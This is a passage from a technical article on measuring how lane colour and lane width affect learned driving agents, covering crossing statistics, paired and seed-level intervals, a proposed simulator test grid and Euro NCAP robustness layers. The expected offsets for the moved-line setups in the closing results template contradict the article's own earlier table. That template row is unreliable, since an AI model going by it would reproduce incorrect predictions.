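| Share of time over a line | 0.07% | 5.7% |
| Crossings per hour, centred | 2.1 | 113 |
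| Crossings per hour, 10 cm off centre | 4.1 | 136 |

Unchanged steering would therefore produce a 53-fold increase in crossings. An agent whose crossings rise only 30-fold has steered more precisely in the narrow lane, although the raw count alone would suggest that its steering got worse.

The formula is sensitive to its inputs. If the true standard deviation is 28 centimetres and the ratio σᵥ/σ stays the same, crossings in the wide lane become more than three times as frequent, and the expected increase from the wide lane to the narrow one drops from 53-fold to about 24-fold. The normal distribution may also describe a learned policy poorly. If an agent usually drives almost perfectly but swerves badly once an hour, it crosses the line in both lanes when it swerves, so narrowing the lane adds few crossings.

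Positions recorded in the wide lane can be used to estimate how many crossings to expect in the narrow lane if the agent's steering doesn't change, without assuming a normal distribution. The tester counts how often the side of the car would have crossed lines drawn 0.475 metres from the sides of a centred car. If the recordings give 113 crossings per hour and the agent makes 200 per hour in the real narrow lane, its steering has become worse. This method needs long recordings, because large deviations are rare. The lane must also narrow equally from both sides, because otherwise a good driver would move to the new centre.

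### Distance from the lane centre

Since the same steering produces such different infraction counts, a direct measure of steering is useful. The sideways error, the car's average distance from the lane centre in metres, stays the same if the lane narrows but the car steers as before. A change in this error is therefore a sign that the new width has affected the policy.

Dividing the error by the lane width gives the share of the lane that the error takes up. An error of 25 centimetres is 7.1% of a 3.5 metre lane and 9.1% of a 2.75 metre lane, so this measure rises in the narrower lane even though the steering hasn't changed. It also doesn't account for the vehicle's width. A truck 2.5 metres wide with the same error in the 3.5 metre lane also gets 7.1%, but its side margin is only 50 centimetres, compared with the car's 85. Dividing the error by the side margin gives 29% for the car and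 50% for the truck, which better reflects how close each is to the lines. That ratio grows without limit as the vehicle's width approaches the lane's, so it isn't suitable for lanes barely wider than the vehicle.

Average error can't replace the crossing count, because the two can rank agents differently. On unfamiliar lane-following routes in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, one of the five agents had the smallest average error, 0.71 metres from the centre, but crossed lines 168 times per kilometre. It had learned from sparse rewards, with failed attempts relabelled as successes at reaching some other goal. The agent trained on dense rewards averaged 0.82 metres from the centre but crossed lines only 69 times per kilometre. The first agent may have swayed across lines often, while the second may have stayed on one side for longer.

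An agent can also have a low crossing rate and still keep its lane poorly. In Town04, the other test town of *Dreaming Across Towns*, the basic agent had the lowest crossing rate of all 11 variants but the largest average error, 1.15 metres. A car that crosses a line and stays beyond it adds only one crossing, however long it stays there, so the time spent over the line would be a better measure of such a departure.

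Early endings can also make the average error look too small, as they may have done in the snow tests.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose yellow lines raise agent A's crossings from 2 to 10 and agent B's from 20 to 40, over equal distances. B has more additional crossings (20 against 8), but A's count grows by a larger factor (5 against 2).

*Driving Beyond Privilege* reports lane crossings per kilometre for overtaking agents on familiar and unfamiliar routes. The agent with relabelled attempts went from 300 on familiar routes to 517 on unfamiliar ones, and the agent that reused another's internal model went from 117 to 305. The increase is larger for the first agent by difference (218 against 187) but larger for the second by ratio (2.6 against 1.7). The first agent also completed only about 1% of drives successfully on the familiar routes, compared with 93% for the second, so its ability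 had much less room to decline.

Dividing an agent's driving score under a disturbance by its score without one can make a weak agent look robust. Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024) calculated this ratio in *S-RAF* for agents including LBC and the stronger InterFuser, which scored 12.5 and 54.4 without a disturbance. With noise added to the satellite positioning, LBC's ratio was 0.999 and InterFuser's was 0.546, but InterFuser still scored about 30, more than twice LBC's score. The researchers warn against reading LBC's ratios as a sign of safety, because LBC completed only 28% of each route on average.

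Their method also uses the lowest score from all runs with a disturbance. A minimum tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so a disturbance tested in ten variants will probably look more harmful than one tested in three, even if the variants are equally difficult.

Whether to compare infraction counts by difference or by ratio depends on how the changed lane affects the agent. If yellow paint causes an occasional swerve unrelated to the agent's ordinary mistakes, it adds a similar number of crossings to every agent, and differences are the natural measure. If it makes every existing weakness proportionally worse, ratios are. In the normal model of a swaying car, both the difference and the ratio change with lane width. A shift of 10 centimetres adds about 2 crossings per hour in the wide lane and 23 in the narrow one, but it multiplies the count by 1.9 in the wide lane and 1.2 in the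 narrow one. A tester comparing differences would conclude that the shift matters more in narrow lanes, while one comparing ratios would conclude the reverse.

Ratios also fail when the control has no infractions. An increase from 0 to 3 has no finite ratio, and if a small constant is added to both counts, the result depends on the constant. The ratio is 7 with 0.5 added and 4 with 1 added. Publishing the counts and distances for both setups lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

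### What counts as one departure

The most successful agent in *Dreaming Across Towns* crossed lane lines about 100 times per kilometre in Town03. At its average speed, that is one crossing every 2.3 seconds. These were probably not all separate departures from the lane. Some may come from different wheels crossing the same line, and others from markings that the car has to cross at junctions.

Suppose one agent drifts onto a line once and oscillates there, producing eight records. Another leaves its lane three times and produces two records each time, one on leaving and one on returning. The first agent has more records than the second (8 versus 6) but fewer departures (1 versus 3).

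One remedy is to merge records into a single departure until the car has been fully inside its lane for a fixed time, such as one second. The count depends on the time chosen. If a car briefly touches the line at 10.0, 10.4, 10.9 and 14.0 seconds, using one second gives two departures, while using five seconds gives one. The tester should therefore choose the time before seeing the results and check whether a different time changes the ranking.

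Crossing counts are very sensitive to trembling because, by Rice's formula, they rise with sideways speed. If the car in the 2.75 metre lane also trembles sideways about once per second, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the number of crossings increases by about 60%, while the share of time over the line rises only from 5.7% to 5.9%. Time over the line doesn't depend on how records are merged, but it can't distinguish one long departure from many short ones, and it keeps increasing if the car stops on the line. The greatest distance over the line shows how severe the worst departure was.

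Separating infractions by cause can help as well. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, defined two rates for this purpose:

static rate = (collisions with fixed objects + driving outside the lane) / number of routes

dynamic rate = (collisions with road users + red lights run + stop signs run) / number of routes

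The static infraction rate mainly reflects steering errors, and the dynamic rate mainly reflects speed errors. The four planners tested differed in how they learned to choose a plan and in whether they predicted positions at fixed times or a path with a separate speed. Two of them had driving scores of 82.6 and 81.8, a difference within the variation between seeds, but their static rates were 0.055 and 0.094, or about 12 and 21 infractions over the benchmark's 220 routes. This difference in steering would matter in a lane test and is not visible in the total score, although with counts this small it could be partly due to chance.

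In another test, Holtz and colleagues removed the shifted and rotated views that had taught one of their planners to recover from drift. The planner's static rate rose from 0.055 to 0.314, while its average error on recorded drives hardly changed (1.43 to 1.47 metres). The static rate is a count per route, so an agent that stops halfway has fewer chances to commit infractions. Dividing by distance would correct this, as long as the agent moves.

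### A reference driver in every setup

A new setup can be difficult for any driver. For example, the narrow lane may have a bend too tight for the car to take without crossing a line. Running a reference driver, such as a rule-based controller that follows the lane centre from the map, can reveal such places. If the controller crosses a line at a bend on every drive, a crossing there by the learned agent is weak evidence against its policy.

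Subtracting the reference driver's infractions from the agent's is less reliable. Suppose the reference driver sways with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. In the 2.75 metre lane its margin is 4.75 standard deviations, so it would cross a line less than once in 100 hours. Its count would be practically zero in both lanes, and subtracting it would leave the learned agent's 53-fold increase unchanged. A precise reference driver shows that a lane is drivable, but not how many more crossings to expect from a less precise driver.

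A controller that gets the lane position from the map doesn't use the painted lines, so it can't show whether yellow lines are hard to see on a pale road. Testing that requires a reference driver who relies on sight, such as a person driving from the same camera image. As the vending machine test showed, a reference driver's failures don't automatically excuse the agent's.

### Paired drives

Differences between routes can hide the effect of a new colour or width. Suppose an agent crosses the lines 10, 0 and 4 times on three routes when they are white, and 11, 2 and 7 times on the same routes when they are yellow. The average increase is 2. Treating the six drives as unrelated gives this average a standard error of 3.9, because the routes differ widely. The increases on the individual routes are 1, 2 and 3, and calculating the standard error from these gives 0.6.

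In a paired test, the tester uses the same trained agent, route, starting position and evaluation seed in both setups. Pairing stops helping if one drive ends early, because the two counts then cover different stretches of road. The tester can compare the part both drives covered, but must also report the early ending. Random differences in the simulation also weaken the pairing, so the tester needs to repeat each pair several times.

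Khanzada and Kwon paired differently designed agents by training seed. In Town04, the 95% interval for the success rate was 84.0% to 87.2% for the best agent and 79.3% to 85.7% for its closest competitor. These intervals overlap, but the average difference between agents with the same seed was 3.1 percentage points, with an interval of 1.3 to 4.9. It isn't obvious why differently designed agents should do well or badly with the same seeds. Perhaps the seed also fixed something they shared, such as the order of the test routes.

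The published averages also don't quite fit the test as described. With five seeds and 60 drives per seed, the average success rate must be a multiple of one third of a percentage point, but the study reports 29.5% and 82.5%, and neither is. The averages may include something the description leaves out, so the narrow intervals deserve some caution.

### Intervals over training seeds and routes

Repeated drives by one trained agent resemble each other more than drives by separately trained agents. If a tester trains 5 agents, drives each 100 times and treats the 500 drives as independent, the interval will usually be too narrow. A common approximation for the effective number of drives is

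effective number = total drives / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of drives per agent and ρ is the correlation between drives by the same agent. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the 500 drives to the equivalent of about 84.

*Dreaming Across Towns* avoids this mistake by first calculating one result per training seed. The interval is then

mean ± t × s / √(number of seeds)

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and t allows for the small number of seeds. For 95% intervals, t is 2.78 with five seeds and 4.30 with three.

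The same calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from three seeds can be. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, the agent trained on dense rewards had 68.8 lane crossings per kilometre on unfamiliar routes, with a standard deviation of 40.7 over three seeds. The interval is 68.8 ± 101. A symmetric interval is a poor choice here because it includes impossible negative rates, but the uncertainty is still large. Khanzada and Kwon call this rate comparable to the 69.0 of the agent that learned from sparse rewards and reused the first agent's internal model. Both agents' results vary so much between seeds that their true rates could still be far apart.

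An interval over training seeds describes how the result might vary if someone retrained the agent and drove the same routes. It doesn't account for the choice of routes, and *Dreaming Across Towns* used only six in each test town. To account for variation in both seeds and routes, the tester can resample them together with the bootstrap from the width sweeps. For each resample, the tester draws a set of seeds and a set of routes, pools the counts and distances for every combination, and calculates the difference or ratio between the setups.

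Both setups must use the same draw, or the benefit of pairing is lost. Resampling adds no information about agents that were never trained. With three seeds, one draw in nine contains the same agent three times, and the estimated spread of the average is about 18% too small. With so few seeds, it is better to show each agent's result separately, with an interval based on the t distribution.

### Infractions that come in clusters

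The test at the start assumed that crossings happen independently. Suppose agent A's 40 km consisted of ten drives of 4 km, and 11 of its 12 crossings happened in a single drive. The average is 1.2 crossings per drive. If crossings were independent, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution and their variance would also be about 1.2, but here it is 12. The standard error of the total rises from 3.5 to about 11, so the p-value of 0.065 is no longer reliable. One bad drive and one other crossing provide much less information than 12 independent crossings.

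A negative binomial model allows for such clusters by letting the variance exceed the mean:

variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the expected count and α measures the clustering. When α is zero, the model reduces to the Poisson distribution. To compare setups, the tester can model the expected count as

ln μ = ln(distance) + a + b × yellow + c × narrow + d × yellow × narrow + seed effect + route effect

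where "yellow" and "narrow" are 1 if the setup has that property and 0 if it doesn't. The distance term turns counts into rates. The value e^b is the ratio by which yellow lines multiply the rate on the wide lane, and e^d shows how much that ratio changes on the narrow lane. The seed and route effects allow some agents and roads to have more infractions than others. If the tester examines many such terms, a correction such as Holm's still applies.

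The model needs enough data to separate these effects. Three training seeds are too few to estimate reliably how much agents vary. If a setup has no infractions at all, the estimated ratio tends towards zero or infinity, and the tester needs either more driving or a method that limits extreme estimates. The distance term also assumes that infractions double when distance doubles, which is wrong for an agent that leaves the road at the first bend and ends its drive there.

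The term for the combination of yellow and narrow, d, needs careful interpretation because the model works with ratios. If yellow paint moved the swaying car by the same 10 centimetres on both lanes, the model would estimate e^d at about 0.63, which would suggest that the paint matters less on narrow lanes. In a second model fitted to the car's average position, d would be zero.

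## A test of lane colour and lane width, designed step by step

Nobody appears to have tested a learned policy in a full-size car on combinations of lane colour and lane width and counted the infractions. *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Li and Okhrin, 2023) reports such a test with small robot cars. Its results are hard to interpret, but the reasons help in designing a better test.

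### Six setups on a robot track

The robots drive on a two-lane track with lanes 23 centimetres wide. Li and Okhrin compared three agents that had performed about equally well in simulation. In the first, hand-written software estimates the robot's position and angle in the lane, and a learned policy drives from those estimates. The second replaces the hand-written software with a neural network. The third, an end-to-end agent, turns camera images directly into commands.

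Each agent then drove a real robot for 180 seconds per setup. An infraction meant that the robot left the road and a person had to put it back.

| Setup | Hand-written vision | Learned vision | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| New colour | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 30 cm lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 cm lane | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| New colour, 30 cm lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New colour, 16 cm lane | 0 | 3 | 7 |

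The agent with hand-written vision had no infractions, but its learned policy never received the new colour. The vision software first adjusts the image so that its main colours match the expected red, yellow, white and grey, then passes only estimates of position and angle to the policy.

The end-to-end agent is more informative about colour. The new paint changed a greenish yellow (193, 227, 18) to a more orange one (230, 198, 0). Brightness, calculated with the standard greyscale weights, fell only from 193 to 185, so the change was mainly in hue. Infractions rose from 1 to 7. If the true rates were equal and infractions were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. On the 30 and 16 centimetre lanes, the new colour did not change this agent's infraction count, although Li and Okhrin describe a consistent decline as conditions moved further from the simulation.

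Some of the extra infractions in the width test could also come from following the lane correctly. The two new widths add up to 46 centimetres, the same as two ordinary lanes, which suggests that the researchers moved only the line between the lanes. A robot that moved to the middle of the 16 centimetre lane would have driven 3.5 centimetres closer to the edge of the road than one that ignored the line and kept its usual distance, so it would have been more likely to leave the road. Crossing the middle line did not count as an infraction, so a count of zero doesn't prove that a robot stayed in its lane.

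The narrow lane was always the outer ring of the track and the wide lane the inner one, so the bends differed as well as the width. Each count appears to come from a single drive, which covers only about 70 metres at the typical speed of 0.4 metres per second.

A better test would keep the road the same, count line crossings, record the car's position and include several trained copies of each agent. The simulator test proposed below would do this, but nobody has run it.

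### Rules the policy may have learned

Suppose a camera-based policy has learned to drive a car 1.8 metres wide on a one-way road with white lines. The lane is 3.5 metres wide between the inner edges of the lines, and the asphalt is 5.5 metres wide with grass on both sides. To drive well, the policy has to find the lines and choose a position between them, and it could do each in more than one way.

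The policy might find the lines with a brightness rule, which responds to any strip brighter than the road, or with a hue rule, which responds only to the hue of the training lines. The training lines are white, which has no hue, so the hue rule would respond only to bright lines without colour. The policy might then position the car with a centring rule, which keeps it halfway between the lines, or with a right-line rule, which keeps the car's centre 1.75 metres from the right line. On the training road, every combination of these rules produces the same path.

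Maps of the image areas that most affect a network would not show which of the four rules it uses. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) found high activation on the lane markings in a policy trained for the same kind of robot track. All four rules depend on the markings, so any of them could produce such a map.

Changing the lane width distinguishes the two positioning rules. The table assumes the same swaying car as before, with standard deviations of 25 centimetres in sideways position and 15 centimetres per second in sideways speed.

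| Lane width | Rule | Average position | Room on left | Room on right | Crossings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 m | Centring | Centre | 0.475 m | 0.475 m | 113 |
| 2.75 m | Right-line | 37.5 cm left | 0.10 m | 0.85 m | 318 |
| 3.5 m | Either | Centre | 0.85 m | 0.85 m | 2.1 |
| 4.5 m | Centring | Centre | 1.35 m | 1.35 m | Almost 0 |
| 4.5 m | Right-line | 50 cm right | 1.85 m | 0.85 m | 1.1 |

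When the car's centre is 1.75 metres from the right line in the 2.75 metre lane, it is 1 metre from the left line. Half the car's width is 0.9 metres, so its left side is only 10 centimetres from the left line. The right-line rule therefore causes nearly three times as many crossings as the centring rule.

In the 4.5 metre lane, the right-line rule causes no additional infractions. The crossing rate falls by half compared with the training lane, because the left line is too far away to cross. The car drives half a metre from the centre of the lane, but a tester who looked only at the infraction count might conclude that the policy had adapted well to the wider lane.

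A policy may also use both lines but rely on one more than the other. Let u be the weight it gives to the right line and 1 − u the weight it gives to the left. If it tries to keep its training distance of 1.75 metres from each, its average position in a lane of width W is

offset to the right = (u − ½) × (W − 3.5)

The tester can estimate u by plotting the offset against the lane width and adding ½ to the slope. Suppose the car drives 15 centimetres left of centre in the 2.75 metre lane and 20 centimetres right of centre in the 4.5 metre lane. The offset changes by 0.35 metres over 1.75 metres of lane width, a slope of 0.2, so u is 0.7. If the points don't lie close to a straight line, the policy is probably using some other rule.

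### Moving one line at a time

Narrowing the lane equally from both sides makes the crossings easy to compare, but it cannot detect a policy that ignores the paint and drives halfway between the two strips of grass, because that car would stay centred in every lane.

Two extra setups solve this problem. In each, the tester moves one line inwards by 0.75 metres and leaves the other line and the grass in place. The table shows how far the car should move from its old path.

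| Rule | Right line moves in | Left line moves in |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | 37.5 cm left | 37.5 cm right |
| Right-line | 75 cm left | Stays |
| Left-line | Stays | 75 cm right |
| Halfway between the grass | Stays | Stays |

The tester needs more than one of these setups, because if only the right line moved, a car that followed the left line would behave exactly like one that followed the grass. Each of these small conflict tests gives a distance as its result, so the tester can also recognise a policy that compromises between two rules.

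### Separating hue from brightness

The table shows why comparing white with a few strong colours is a poor test of lane colour on asphalt with a brightness of 100, assuming the brightness rule requires a difference of at least 50.

| Line | Brightness | Difference from asphalt | Brightness rule | Hue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 255 | +155 | Finds it | Finds it |
| Yellow | 226 | +126 | Finds it | Misses it |
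| Red | 76 | −24 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Blue | 29 | −71 | Misses it | Misses it |

A policy using either of these two rules would miss red and blue lines, so those colours can't distinguish the rules, even though they may seem to be harder tests than yellow. Blue can instead help identify a policy that follows any sharp change in brightness, including a dark line on a lighter road. Such a policy would find blue lines but not red ones.

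Yellow does distinguish the rules, but it is also 29 steps darker than white. The tester can therefore add a light grey line with the same brightness as yellow, 226. Comparing white with light grey shows the effect of brightness, and comparing light grey with yellow shows the effect of hue.

It is also possible to test several hues at one brightness. These four lines all have a brightness of about 170:

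| Line | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Dark yellow | 192 | 192 | 0 |
| Pink | 255 | 134 | 134 |
| Pale blue | 159 | 159 | 255 |

A brightness rule should treat all four lines alike. The test needs the grey line as a control because all four lines stand out less than white ones. If a distant line covers only two thirds of a pixel, its brightness difference from the asphalt drops from 70 to about 47, just below the threshold in this example.

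Lines of equal brightness can still contrast differently with the asphalt in individual colour channels, and a network may rely mainly on one channel. In the blue channel, for example, the pale blue line is much brighter than the asphalt and the dark yellow one much darker. The tester can check for such reliance by comparing the results with the values in each channel.

Lighting, shadows and camera exposure change the colours set in the simulator. The tester should therefore measure the lines and the asphalt in the images that reach the policy, and adjust the paint until the brightness values match in those images.

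### Choosing the setups

The main grid crosses three line colours (white, light grey and yellow) with three lane widths (2.75, 3.5 and 4.5 metres), which gives nine setups. The narrowest lane leaves the car much less room than in training, and the widest leaves it much more. At least three widths are needed to check whether the car's offset changes linearly with lane width.

This grid would not show the exact width at which an agent starts to fail. If the agent drives well at 3.5 metres and badly at 2.75, the tester can then test widths between them in 10-centimetre steps and report these drives separately.

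Each setup needs a control. The control for yellow is light grey at the same width, and the control for light grey is white at the same width. The control for a narrow or wide lane is a lane of the same colour at 3.5 metres.

Seven further setups help to explain the results. Two use the lanes in which only one line moves, four use the lines with a brightness of 170 on a 3.5 metre lane, and the last has no lines. If the agent drives just as well without lines, it doesn't need the paint on this road, and good results with yellow lines are little evidence of how it handles colour. If it drives badly without lines and in much the same way with yellow ones, it probably doesn't recognise the yellow lines.

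Everything else should stay the same, including the thickness and pattern of the lines, because an unfamiliar pattern may have caused the failure that Osiński and colleagues observed. The boundaries used to count crossings should move with the lines. In the setup without lines, the boundaries should stay where the lines would have been.

The tester should train at least 14 copies of the agent, so that a common reaction to the new lanes is likely to show up. Every copy should drive the same routes in every setup.

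When the car leaves the asphalt, the simulator could put it back in the middle of the lane 50 metres further on instead of ending the drive, much as a person did with the robots. All agents would then attempt nearly the same road, and the report would give the number of resets as well as the number of crossings. A reset removes any accumulated error, so counting only crossings would make an agent with many resets look better than it is.

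### Checking that the car fits

A car needs more width in a bend than on a straight road, because its front wheels follow a wider curve than its rear wheels. For a wheelbase L and a bend of radius R, the additional width is approximately

L² / (2R)

In a bend with a radius of 65 metres, a car with a 2.7 metre wheelbase needs about 6 centimetres of extra width. The 2.75 metre lane then leaves about 45 centimetres on each side. A truck with a 6 metre wheelbase would need 28 centimetres of extra width in the same bend, so a route that suits the car may not suit the truck.

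Speed also limits how tight the bends can be. At 50 km/h, a bend with a radius of 65 metres produces a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. This is firm but manageable on dry asphalt, so the proposed routes have no tighter bends. A reference driver that follows the map should drive each route once at every lane width before any learned agent does. If the reference driver crosses a line, the tester should measure the bend before removing the route.

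### How far to drive

A test with too little driving can fail to show that a lane colour worsens lane-keeping. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and testers often aim for 80%.

The calculation is easiest with square roots. If crossings are independent, the square root of a count has a standard deviation of about ½ whether the expected count is 20 or 200. Let r₀ be the number of crossings per kilometre in the control setup and r₁ the number in the changed setup. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the distance needed in each setup is

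distance = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2 × (√r₁ − √r₀)²)

Each agent has to drive about 76 kilometres in each setup for the test to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6 crossings per kilometre. At that distance, the expected counts are about 23 and 46 crossings. Detecting a smaller difference requires much more driving, but less is needed when crossing rates are higher.

| Control rate per km | Changed rate per km | Distance per setup |
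|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 259 km |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 76 km |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 24 km |
| 3 | 6 | 8 km |

If crossings come in clusters, the distance must be multiplied by the ratio of the variance of the crossing counts to their mean. A ratio of 3 raises the distance from 76 kilometres to about 230. Correcting for several comparisons also increases the distance. With eight comparisons, the strictest significance threshold in Holm's method is 0.05 / 8, and meeting it with 80% power raises the original 76 kilometres to about 124.

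Detecting an interaction takes even more driving. Suppose the rate is 0.3 in three of the four setups and 0.6 in the fourth. The calculation now includes the random variation of four counts instead of two, which doubles the distance to about 152 kilometres per setup.

Measuring the car's position can reveal a small change in steering after much less driving than counting its crossings. Suppose yellow paint moves the swaying car 10 centimetres to the right at 50 km/h. Counting crossings would take about 625 kilometres per setup to detect this shift in the 3.5 metre lane, where crossings are rare, and about 185 kilometres in the 2.75 metre lane. Averaging the car's position would take about 14 kilometres if the position provides roughly one independent reading every 10 seconds.

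The proposal therefore uses long drives to measure how much harm a change does and shorter ones to find out which rule the policy follows. Each agent drives 76 kilometres in each of the six grid setups with lanes 2.75 or 3.5 metres wide. It drives 20 kilometres in each of the other ten setups, enough to measure its average position to within about 4 centimetres. The total is 656 kilometres per agent and 9,184 kilometres for all 14 agents, or about 184 hours of simulated driving at 50 km/h.

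These distances depend on an initial guess about the crossing rate. The tester can instead measure this rate in a pilot drive with the control setup. The tester should still fix the final distance before looking at the results with yellow lines, because stopping as soon as a difference appears would make false positives more likely.

### Fixed routes or an automated search

The drives so far use routes chosen in advance. Software can instead search for roads on which the agent fails. Biagiola and colleagues described each road as a short series of points joined by a smooth curve. A road was valid if it fitted inside a 250 by 250 square, did not cross itself and had different start and end points.

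Their search algorithm, MapElites, sorts roads into the cells of a map by features of the road and the driving. It then alters promising roads to fill more cells and find harder examples. The finished map shows how likely the agent is to fail in each cell, so the tester gets a range of failures instead of many versions of the same bend.

A search can find failures that fixed routes miss. If an agent fails on 2% of roads, there is a 36% chance that 50 randomly chosen roads will include no failure. Biagiola and colleagues kept the line colours fixed, but a tester could also let the search vary colour and lane width. The search might then reveal that the agent fails only with dull yellow lines in lanes about 2.9 metres wide, a combination that isn't in the grid.

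A search looks for difficult roads, so its failures don't show how often the agent fails on ordinary ones. Separate searches with white and yellow lines are also hard to compare. The yellow search may find more failures because the agent drives worse with yellow lines, or because the software happened to find a difficult type of bend earlier.

Reusing the failing roads found with white lines can also be misleading. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of failing on any road, purely at random, and fails on 20 of 1,000 roads with white lines. If the tester repaints the lines on those 20 roads yellow, the agent will probably fail on none or one of them. Yellow paint would seem to have nearly eliminated the failures. Driving the same roads again with white lines would give a similar result and expose the mistake.

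A colour test could borrow a procedure from Biagiola and colleagues, who searched separately in two simulators, ran the roads found in each simulator in the other, and combined the results. A tester could search once with white lines and once with yellow, combine the two sets of roads, and run them all again in both colours with new evaluation seeds. Biagiola and colleagues also reported a failure only when it occurred in both simulators, which helps to exclude failures caused by one simulator's graphics or physics.

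The fixed grid should come first because it measures how much each change matters on a known set of roads. A search can then look for serious failures that the grid missed. The search results belong in a separate table, and every road the search produces needs the same check that the car fits.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, added what it calls robustness layers to its official test programme in 2026. Each layer changes one condition of a standard test, such as the lane markings, the lighting or the position of another vehicle.

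One layer covers the appearance of the lane boundary. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) lists road edges and lane lines of different colour, width, type and radius, where "width" means the thickness of the line. The lane on the test track stays between 3.5 and 3.7 metres wide, so the layer includes line colour but not lane width.

Euro NCAP also switches lane centring off and lets the car drift towards the road edge at 0.2 to 0.7 metres per second. The emergency system passes if it keeps the tyre from going more than 10 centimetres over the edge. This doesn't measure continuous steering, so a learned policy that steers all the time would need a different test. The controlled drift is still a good way to check whether the policy can recover.

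Lane markings have little effect on the score. Robustness in the road-edge test is worth half a point, divided equally among four layers, so the appearance of the lane boundary accounts for 0.125 of the protocol's 20 points. A car can earn this only if it gets at least half the points in the standard road-edge tests.

Most of the evidence for this layer comes from the manufacturer. Under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), the company ticks a box, describes how it validated the system and supplies at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds. The template doesn't specify which line colours or thicknesses the clips must show. Euro NCAP can check the claim during a drive on public roads. In lane departure tests, the track variations in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) change only where another vehicle starts and where it would be hit, not the markings.

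Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the programme could not systematically measure the effect of lane markings while developing the layers. They expect official tests from 2026 onwards to provide more evidence. Short clips can show that a system recognises a yellow line, but testing whether the colour makes lane departures more likely requires a matching drive on white lines.

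Before Euro NCAP's track tests begin, manufacturers predict whether the car will pass, and the laboratory then checks a random selection of those predictions. The developer of a learned policy could usefully do the same by publishing the expected offset and crossing rate for each setup before an outside tester chooses which setups to run.

### A table for the results

The template below is for one trained agent, and a full report would include one for each copy. Offsets are measured from the centre of the current lane. The expected offsets assume that the policy can find the lines, so an offset far from both predictions suggests that the policy either uses another positioning rule or fails to recognise the paint.

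A crossing begins when the side of the car passes the inner edge of a line and ends when the car has been fully inside the lane for one second. Sway is the standard deviation of the car's sideways position. The tester should also publish the average speed and the time spent over the lines.

| Setup | Control | Expected offset: centring | Expected offset: right-line | Measured offset | Sway | Distance | Crossings | Resets |
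|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 3.5 m | Training setup | 0 | 0 | | | | | |
| Light grey, 3.5 m | White, 3.5 m | 0 | 0 | | | | | |
| Yellow, 3.5 m | Light grey, 3.5 m | 0 | 0 | | | | | |
| White, 2.75 m | White, 3.5 m | 0 | 37.5 cm left | | | | | |
| Light grey, 2.75 m | White, 2.75 m | 0 | 37.5 cm left | | | | | |
| Yellow, 2.75 m | Light grey, 2.75 m | 0 | 37.5 cm left | | | | | |
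| White, 4.5 m | White, 3.5 m | 0 | 50 cm right | | | | | |
| Light grey, 4.5 m | White, 4.5 m | 0 | 50 cm right | | | | | |
| Yellow, 4.5 m | Light grey, 4.5 m | 0 | 50 cm right | | | | | |
| Right line moved in, white | White, 3.5 m | 0 | 37.5 cm left | | | | | |
| Left line moved in, white | White, 3.5 m | 0 | 37.5 cm left | | | | | |
| Grey at brightness 170, 3.5 m | White, 3.5 m | 0 | 0 | | | | | |
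| Dark yellow at 170, 3.5 m | Grey at 170, 3.5 m | 0 | 0 | | | | | |
| Pink at 170, 3.5 m | Grey at 170, 3.5 m | 0 | 0 | | | | | |
| Pale blue at 170, 3.5 m | Grey at 170, 3.5 m | 0 | 0 | | | | | |
| No lines, 3.5 m | White, 3.5 m | No prediction | No prediction | | | | | |
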